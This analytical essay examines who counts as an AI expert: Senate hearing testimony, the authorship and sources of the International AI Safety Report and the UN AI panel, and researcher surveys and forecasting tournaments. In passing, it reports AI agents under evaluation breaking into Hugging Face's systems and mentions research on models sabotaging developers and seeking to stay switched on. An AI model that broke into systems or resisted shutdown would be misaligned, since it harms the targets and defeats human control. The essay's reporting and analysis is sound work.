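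Amodei's best-known statement that day combined fact testimony with expert opinion. He reported that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists on whether AI could help people misuse biology, and had found that existing tools could supply some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He then gave his opinion that a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. In his spoken testimony, he gave no measurements that would let a senator check the extrapolation.

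Bengio said his calculations suggested that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he did not describe the calculations, so his estimate was also hard to check.

The press gave Amodei's warning the most attention. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* led with it, and the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) named no other witness. This resembles the preference for company speakers in AI coverage generally, but Amodei had also given reporters a specific danger and a near date, whereas Bengio had said that AI might reach human level in a few years or a couple of decades.

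### September 2024: what the insiders had seen

For its sixth hearing, the subcommittee deliberately sought people who had been inside the companies. In *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Senator Blumenthal's office promised testimony about "experts' firsthand experience in the industry". Hawley gave a second reason (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He said the executives who had testified earlier "always seem to have a very significant financial interest", while these witnesses had less reason to paint a rosy picture.

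The Senate Judiciary Committee's official witness list, *Oversight of AI* (2024), identified Mitchell and Saunders by their former jobs at Google and OpenAI, but Toner by her post at Georgetown and Harris by his posts at Berkeley and a California policy group. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, called all four "industry insiders".

Saunders gave the clearest fact testimony, describing things outsiders could not have observed. He had spent three years at OpenAI researching how to keep AI systems under human control. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he wrote that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He told the senators that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused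 would lose their shares in it. He also said the company promised customers a release date before working out how much safety testing would fit.

Other parts of his testimony did not depend on his having worked at OpenAI. He discussed o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing and seven months after he resigned. He knew about it from the company's public statements, which any professor could also have read. His view that human-level AI might arrive in as little as three years was expert opinion, and so was his doubt that OpenAI would be ready for it.

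Toner's position was less straightforward because she had served on OpenAI's board but never on its staff, and board members depend heavily on what managers tell them. Hawley reminded her that she had publicly accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. When Blumenthal asked about the basis for her written remark about fragile "internal guardrails", she cited two incidents that the press had already reported. In one, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. The other was a rushed product launch after she had left. She said her confidentiality obligations limited how far she could elaborate, so she may have told the senators less about the events she knew best than about others.

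Hawley also asked Toner whether Altman had testified accurately in 2023 when he said that OpenAI tested its models extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing them. She said the company's activities could be described that way, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided, which the statement Hawley quoted had left open.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said that lab staff and policymakers differed most over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person. Many people in the companies expected it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Her contacts made her a good witness to what those people believed, but their belief is only weak evidence that AGI will arrive that soon. Toner distinguished their forecasts from fact and wrote that she did not know how long there was to prepare.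 Her arguments about China rested on research at her Georgetown centre, so an academic with no contacts at OpenAI could have made them.

Mitchell and Harris described how large companies reward their staff. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony* that promotions and pay rises at Google pushed people to launch products, so she and her colleagues turned a safety practice into something they could launch. They created "model cards", documents that state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Harris recalled an acquaintance at Facebook who avoided safety teams because preventing a problem leaves nothing to show in a performance review.

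Mitchell spoke after Harris at the hearing, so her agreement with him there might have meant little on its own, but her written statement already made the same point: "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". They had reached the same conclusion at different companies, and Goldman thought such independent agreement should sway a listener.

An exchange late in the hearing showed that working at a company does not guarantee knowing what it hosts. Harris said that Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked, still hosted versions of an image generator trained on data containing images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell replied that she had not been aware of it. Harris, an outsider, had learned this while researching an article.

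The senators often asked the insiders about subjects well outside their industry experience, including journalism, election law and civil liability. At the end, Blumenthal invited them to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. That period ends in September 2027, but a 10% forecast can be reasonable whether or not the event happens. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. Harris, a sociologist by training, said he had attended Russell's conferences and found it hard to decide where he stood. Toner did not offer a date. All four had experience inside the industry, but they did not share a view of the future. Blumenthal said he would not have believed anyone who told him there were five or ten years to spare.

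### Whether senators took up the industry's framing

Leach supports the claim about framing mainly by comparing remarks from witnesses and senators. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. Blumenthal later listed the same two goals among AI's "enormously productive uses", and Leach argues that senators tended to drop the industry's qualifications. Dally said the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Dally wanted to preserve the US lead in AI and Gupta warned against copying China's regulations, while Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that would strengthen the Chinese system.

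The dates undermine some of these comparisons. Booker and Coons spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023. Dally testified that September and Gupta the following April, so neither senator could have got his view from their testimony. The senators might have got their views from Altman, Montgomery, lobbyists or newspapers, but Leach's quotations do not show that they did.

Some of the quotations also read differently in full. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Blumenthal ends his sentence about cancer and climate change by calling them "potentially productive uses", which restores much of the caution missing from the shortened quotation. Leach quotes Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" just before Gupta's case for light regulation, but Klobuchar was asking for guardrails when she used it in her opening remarks in July, before any witness had spoken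 that day.

Russell's testimony further complicates the claim that the idea spread from companies to senators. He told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and a few sentences later recalled Alan Turing's warning that machines could take control. The figure is the most extravagant estimate of benefits that Leach quotes. Leach notes that Russell gave no evidence for it and treats the remark as a sign of how widely the industry's belief had spread. But the appendix lists Russell only as an academic, and professors and executives could both have got the belief from a common source, such as decades of research aimed at building AGI. To show that senators got the idea from companies, a study would need to compare what each senator said before and after hearing from those companies.

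Industry witnesses did not share one position either. Amodei wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests, some of them run by outsiders, before any public release. Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Amodei warned of "truly autonomous" models that might threaten humanity. Dally called uncontrollable AGI science fiction, according to Tiber Creek Group's *9.12 SJC Subcmte Hearing AI Oversight* (2023).

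A company that publicly asks for regulation may not support an actual bill. Harris, who had worked on legislation in California, told the 2024 hearing that technology lobbyists asked legislators to replace "shall" with "may", which turned duties into suggestions. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework still went beyond voluntary promises and included licences for high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body and legal liability for harm.

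Leach's argument is strongest on the options that senators dismissed. Bengio and Russell had both signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, but neither repeated the call in his spoken testimony that July. Blumenthal raised the idea, said "I don't think it's going to happen", and moved on without asking either witness why he had signed.

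## Who writes the international scientific reports on AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the two professors at the July 2023 Senate hearing, has since led two groups of experts that assess AI for governments. He chaired the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. He also co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Unlike a Senate witness, these groups have to produce a shared text, so it matters who drafts it, who can change it and where the evidence comes from.

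### How the safety report takes shape

In the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise research on AI systems that can perform many kinds of task, without recommending policies. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, a commentary on Bengio's appointments, Kahl (2026) writes that the chair also had authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers.

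Two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24 produced the text. Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to an expert advisory panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers and the chair considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.

Governments take part through the advisory panel, whose 32 members were nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. The United States, home of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is not among the 29. The panel gave only technical feedback and could not veto any sentence. Governments have much more power over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*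 (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

The writers therefore decide what the safety report says, but they are not entirely independent of government. The UK's science and technology department publishes the report, and nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The other five work for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Kahl reports that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, awarded without competition, partly so that Mila could employ researchers and writers who answered to the report's chair. A minister later told the House of Lords that officials had assessed conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but did not say whether the government would publish a summary of the assessment.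 Kahl treats this as a question for the government and makes no allegation against Bengio.

Decisions about scope can also affect whose research the report relies on. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues later dropped these topics to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, where they thought the science was most uncertain. Since research on ethics and bias comes mainly from universities, the narrower scope may have made the report more dependent on company research.

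### Who the writers work for

The table counts each writer and senior adviser once, under the affiliation in the report's contributor list. It leaves out Bengio, whose entry names a university and two institutes, and the 32 members of the advisory panel, whose employers the report does not list.

| Listed affiliation | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|
| University | 14 | 17 |
| Research institute, think tank or non-profit | 16 | 7 |
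| Government agency | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 2 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 24 |

None of the 33 writers has a listed post at a frontier developer, and only 14 (42%) are at universities. Including four people at research institutes (Inria, Mila, the Alan Turing Institute and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen) raises the academic total to 18, or 55%. Most of the others work for think tanks and small research organisations such as Epoch AI, Forethought and Apollo Research. Professors make up a larger share of the senior advisers, who comment on the draft but do not control it.

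Current affiliations also don't show some ties to companies. Girish Sastry, whom the report lists as independent, co-wrote OpenAI's 2021 paper on models that write code. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto co-wrote Anthropic's 2024 study of whether AI models could sabotage their developers' work. Such ties may weaken a writer's independence, but they also bring in some of the practical knowledge that a team without company staff might lack.

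Eighteen companies reviewed the combined draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 30 organisations were listed as civil society reviewers, though one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. Five of the civil society reviewers, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also employ one of the writers, so their comments are less independent of the text than an outside reviewer's would be. Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, who testified at the Senate's 2024 hearing, were among the informal reviewers.

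### How much of the evidence comes from companies

The report's reference list marks a source as "industry-affiliated" if a for-profit AI company published it or more than half of its authors work for one. The next table counts those marks in the first 500 references. The list isn't divided by chapter, so the boundaries between subjects are based on the sources' titles.

| Subject | References | Marked as industry | Share |
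|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is and what it can do (1–281) | 281 | 92 | 33% |
| AI-generated content and crime (282–335) | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Influence and manipulation (336–441) | 106 | 15 | 14% |
| Cyberattacks (442–500) | 59 | 24 | 41% |
| Total | 500 | 135 | 27% |

Companies supply a large minority of these sources, and their share is highest on subjects where outsiders have the most trouble collecting evidence. A university team can recruit volunteers and measure whether a chatbot changes their opinions, but it can't search a developer's logs for hackers who used its model.

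The 33% for the first subject overstates how much its findings rely on company claims. Of those 92 sources, 31 appear in a table of example AI systems, where a product's maker is the natural source. Without the table's 39 references, the share falls to 25% (61 of 242).

The marks are also unreliable. OpenAI's well-known paper on training models to follow instructions is unmarked, as is the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most leading models. A survey by the consultancy McKinsey is marked. On cyberattacks, at least ten of the 24 marked sources are publications from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, while others come from security firms such as CrowdStrike, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. So the 27% is a rough figure for industry as a whole, and the share from frontier developers is probably smaller.

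A count of sources also gives every source equal weight, although one company document can be the only support for an important finding. One such finding relies on a developer's account of its own tests. Bengio and colleagues write in their executive summary that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models might help novices develop biological weapons.

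The writers attribute the judgement to the developers and report only that the developers failed to rule out a danger. They add that it is hard to know how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back. Elsewhere in the summary, they warn that pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world risk and that developers have reasons to keep important information private. They do not mention there whether anyone outside the companies repeated the tests.

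The developers' position in 2025 neither confirms nor refutes Dario Amodei's forecast to the Senate about biological weapons, because they said only that they could not rule out the possibility.

The writers are less consistent about cyberattacks. In their list of key developments, they attribute the finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI to "security analyses by AI companies", but in the executive summary they state much the same finding as fact. That confidence may be justified, since the references also include threat assessments from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the US intelligence services. But someone who reads only the summary would not learn that companies supplied part of the evidence.

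### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN General Assembly set up its panel in August 2025 to write a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military. Euronews (2026) quoted UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying the panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes how the UN chose the panel's members. An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each of the 40 places. The selectors assessed candidates' expertise in AI and related fields, then considered the range of disciplines, balance of regions and sexes, inclusion of developing countries, and government nominations. No country could have more than two members. Guterres proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February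 2026. According to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), they serve for three years.

This procedure does not pick only the people with the most citations or the best jobs. Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Still, about 30 of the 40 biographies in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* mention a post at a university or academic research centre, a much higher proportion than among the safety report's writers.

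Unlike the safety report's writing team, the panel also includes company employees. Eight members' biographies list a current post at a company, counting small AI firms and the Russian bank Sberbank. Three more members founded or co-founded a technology company but list no current post there, so 11 members, or 28%, have company ties. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counts only members whose main job is at a large American technology company, and finds four. This matches the biographies, which list Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Short biographies can omit consultancies, shares and research grants, so 11 may be too low.

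UN officials called the panel "fully independent" even though it includes these employees. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Barral does not represent Google DeepMind. They must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed safeguards where necessary, such as having a member withdraw from certain matters. Serving in a personal capacity and disclosing an interest do not remove it, because a member who works for Meta still depends on the company for a salary.

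### The panel's first report

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. It also describes a problem for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

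In a United Nations press release, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee does not show that such harm is likely.

Bengio and colleagues had described the same problem five months earlier in the safety report, calling it the "evidence dilemma". The UN panel and the safety report share several people besides Bengio. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the safety report. Balaraman Ravindran sits on the UN panel and was on the safety report's advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was also on that advisory panel. Under Goldman's analysis of agreement between experts, the later report adds less support than it would if a separate group had written it.

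The same caution applies to the appointments. Kahl notes that when the British government made Bengio chair of the safety report, it cited his place on a UN advisory board as one of his credentials. Bengio also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Kahl says the public record does not show whether each institution judged his work for itself or later ones relied partly on the judgement of earlier ones.

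### Objections to the panel

Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, made the most detailed case against the panel's claim to independence. They mainly object that the public cannot check this claim. The panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and it did not publish its members' declarations of interest. They say these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of the researchers, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

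The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The UN panel, like the IPCC, keeps declarations confidential, and Tucker and colleagues want it to move towards the European Medicines Agency's approach. They also want rules on when members must withdraw and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. Kahl's account suggests that the UN already agrees such withdrawals with individual members, but outsiders cannot tell whether these arrangements are adequate.

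Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel relies heavily on figures from developers and closely connected groups for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Removing every company employee from the panel would not solve this, because the safety report has no company writers and still takes many of its sources on capabilities from industry. Readers of either report need to know which claims are supported only by a company's own statements and how the writers allowed for that.

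Tucker and colleagues also think the panel gave much more attention to catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, and that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. Unless the panel explains how it ranked its subjects, nobody can tell whether it judged catastrophic risks more important or simply had more members who study them. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, though he acknowledges that the report elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

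Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations article that states disagreed about their own influence over the panel but widely agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies. He doubts whether this is possible when four members work for such companies. He also notes that the resolution creating the panel did not explain how the panel would set its rules of procedure.

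In September 2026, the dispute extended to donors. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Ahmed also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Counting members' employers would miss such ties, including any among the safety report's writers.

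The UN has answered some of the doubts about political control of its Scientific Panel on AI. Tucker and colleagues were unsure whether states would filter the panel's reports. In its published answers, the panel says that its findings need no review or approval from the UN, and that the UN staff who support it do not direct its scientific work. It also says that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose company ties, but this does not meet the request to publish their declarations.

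### Company staff as reviewers or as members

The safety report lets company staff comment on the text, and the UN panel lets them help write it. The case for the safety report's approach is that its conclusions may influence regulation of AI companies, and someone whose employer could lose money from a finding should not decide how strongly to word it. As reviewers, company staff can still correct mistakes about their own products, and the writers can ignore comments that seem self-serving.

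The drawback is that the writers may not know about the most capable models. The February 2026 report used evidence published before December 2025, and developers test models privately before announcing them. A company reviewer might know that a paragraph is out of date but be forbidden to say so. The writers know about this problem. Two of them, Charlotte Stix and Girish Sastry, co-wrote a 2025 paper on how companies use AI systems internally.

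Having company employees as members, though, may not give the UN panel much more information about the most advanced models. None of its members lists a job at OpenAI or Anthropic. Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems, and Barral's biography mentions AI research and healthcare, so they may not work on their companies' most advanced models. Even a member who did would probably have to keep the details confidential, as Toner said she had to when she testified about OpenAI. Company employees can still explain how companies train and test models, and notice when a colleague has misunderstood the process. Whether that is worth the loss of independence depends on how much of this knowledge the panel could get from former employees or from outside experts, whom its rules allow it to consult.

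The panel's first short report on a single issue shows that outsiders can assess an incident once it is public. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's assessment of the incident that September. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It had no member from OpenAI, but it wrote after the event. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, such short reports receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

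Both bodies summarise existing research, and neither is a regulator. An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal data, as METR had at Anthropic in 2026, can examine some of the information that neither body can see. Without such evaluations, their knowledge of unreleased models depends largely on what developers choose to share.

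## Who counts as an expert in surveys and forecasts

A survey can collect the opinions of thousands of researchers, far more than the 40 people on the UN's panel, but its designers still have to decide whom to invite. Statisticians call the list or rule that determines who can take part the sampling frame. When a newspaper reports that "AI experts" see a 5% chance of human extinction, "experts" means the people in the survey's sampling frame who chose to reply.

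The choice of whom to survey matters, and three surveys made it differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a small group of academics, industry staff and safety researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI preprint authors and compared their answers with those of the British public.

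| | Conference and journal authors | Small mixed group | Preprint authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Authors of 2022 papers at six leading venues | Mostly conference authors, plus doctoral students, personal contacts and safety fellows | Authors of AI preprints from January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Invitations | 18,459 working addresses | 1,090 | 99,516 |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 111 | 4,260 |
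| Response rate | 15% | About 10% | 7.6% started, 5.3% finished |
| Main question on risk | Probability of human extinction or something similar | Agreement with nine statements about AI | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Main result | Medians of 5% or 10% | 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated | 3% named existential risk |

The two large surveys chose respondents from lists of published authors, and neither required any work on safety. They could therefore include someone with a single paper on image compression as an expert on whether AI will end civilisation, and exclude a lab engineer who had spent years testing models for dangerous behaviour but had not published in the venues they covered.

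### Published researchers on human extinction

To recruit respondents for the survey reported in their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected about 21,800 names in October 2023 from the previous year's papers at five conferences and one journal. They found email addresses for 92% of them. They described the subject only vaguely in the invitations to avoid attracting people with strong views about it, and offered $50 because a pilot had shown that payment increased replies.

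Respondents who were asked directly about extinction each saw one of three versions of the question. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. A second group, whose question added "within the next 100 years", also had a median of 5%. A third group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

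The third answer should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The averages show the same reversal (19.4% for the third, 16.2% for the first), as they did in the team's 2022 survey. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made extinction easier to imagine.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds much the same, the date was 2116. On the question about tasks, the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the even chance 34 years away, while the half who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

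Grace and colleagues accept that these effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, and that their respondents were experts in AI rather than in forecasting. They also looked for signs that people worried about AI were more likely to reply, and found none large enough to change the results much. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. This low share is reassuring about that bias, but it also means that most of these experts had not studied the question closely.

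The survey reflects what researchers thought in 2023, when they gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047. Grace and colleagues report that the date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. Opinion may have shifted a good deal since 2023 as well, which is a reason not to quote 2047 as researchers' current view.

### Preprint authors and their main worry

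O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities of this kind at all. They argue that the 2023 survey presented respondents as having special knowledge of the future and hid how varied and uncertain their opinions were. They also point out that the survey is part of a series run by an organisation focused on existential risk.

Their own survey ran in June and July 2024 and offered no payment. They chose preprints partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use them, yet 77% of respondents still worked at universities or research organisations. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis are only about 4% of those invited, so people interested in the subject could easily be over-represented.

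O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers about respondents' main worry into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, a result they call a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

That figure depends partly on how answers were categorized. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Combined, these five categories could account for up to 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use. But combining malicious use with misuse would give up to about 20%, so misuse by people would still be the more common concern.

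The 3% is consistent with the extinction estimates from 2023. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as the main worry, because misinformation is already happening. The spread of false information also ranked first among the 11 scenarios that Grace and colleagues asked respondents to rate, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A newspaper could truthfully report either that more than a third of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or that very few of them name such a catastrophe as their main worry.

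O'Donovan and colleagues reused questions from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics to compare researchers with the public. They found that 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. But when choosing from a list of possible harms, both groups put the same three at the top: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Although the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from only one, the team found no substantial differences when it checked the British researchers separately.

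This survey also found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Similar proportions in each sector thought that computer scientists were best placed to understand the risks. The comparison is rough, and because "company" here means any firm, it does not show what staff at frontier developers think.

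### Knowing machine learning and knowing safety

Field tested the assumption that people who understand machine learning also understand AI safety. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from safety research, then rated their agreement with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

All the academics knew at least a little about logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But 70% of them had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among all respondents the figure was 63%. (The abstract states that only 21% had heard of the idea, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.)

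The people who knew least about AI safety concepts also tended to worry least about catastrophe. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated weakly and negatively (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

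The result is still evidence against treating a machine-learning credential as proof of expertise in safety. A professor who has never come across the main arguments for a danger is poorly placed to say they fail. Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about the harder machine-learning ideas.

Field's test is also biased, because it relies on vocabulary from research on the long-term control of AI. One of the four terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", refers to a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Someone could do excellent work on unsafe medical software without needing the phrase. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and nobody checked whether they could explain the terms.

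### Whether study causes concern

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But people who are already worried may be more likely to study safety. This selection can produce a strong correlation between familiarity and concern even if studying the subject changes nobody's mind.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 machine-learning researchers are worried about catastrophe (the numbers here are invented). If 30% of the worried researchers and 3% of the others read the safety literature, the readers will be 30 worried people and 27 unworried ones. More than half the readers are then worried, compared with about 7% of non-readers, although the reading persuaded no one. Researchers who find the arguments weak may also leave the field early and never describe themselves as safety researchers.

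In the much larger 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher odds of extremely bad outcomes. The larger sample makes this correlation more certain, but it does not show whether the thought or the worry comes first.

Field's survey included a small experiment on this question. Respondents read one of four passages chosen at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This mildly favours the selection explanation, although a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor substitute for years of study. A better test would assign some new doctoral students to a safety course by lottery and record every student's views before and after the course.

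The sample is too small to support detailed conclusions. Field's percentages for respondents' jobs are consistent with 86 respondents: 57 academics, 14 in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. The safety researchers' average ratings are all whole numbers divided by seven, so only seven of them appear to have rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

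On a scale from 1 to 5, seven safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. A group of seven can be enough to reveal a difference this large. Judging by the spread of answers in the whole sample, the gap is more than three times its standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone). But it may only show how academics differ from members of one fellowship, not from safety researchers in general.

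Industry staff averaged 3.57, slightly higher than academics, but the gap is smaller than its standard error. So the survey cannot show whether people in industry are less worried than academics, or which group is right.

### Scored forecasts

To learn which group's beliefs are accurate, and not just what each group believes, someone has to collect dated predictions and score them once the outcomes are known. Goldman favoured this track-record test.

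The largest relevant exercise is a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions (FRI, 2025). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the short-term questions had known answers by mid-2025.

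On those questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, so some kind of expertise helped. But individual participants were no more accurate than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

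The groups did differ on AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
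| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average squared error | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The last row shows the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 8.6% for something that happens has an error of (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored better than the superforecasters, but both groups would have done better on these four questions by answering 50% each time.

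Expecting faster progress did not always make forecasts more accurate. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, where progress was slower than expected. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect faster progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

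Short-term accuracy doesn't show whom to believe about extinction either. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster in the same tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert said 3%, and the median among 15 specialists in existential risk was 4.75%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on such long-term risks.

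The published scores put all the experts in one group, so readers cannot use them to compare experts who worked for AI companies with those who held academic posts.

### Industry staff against academics

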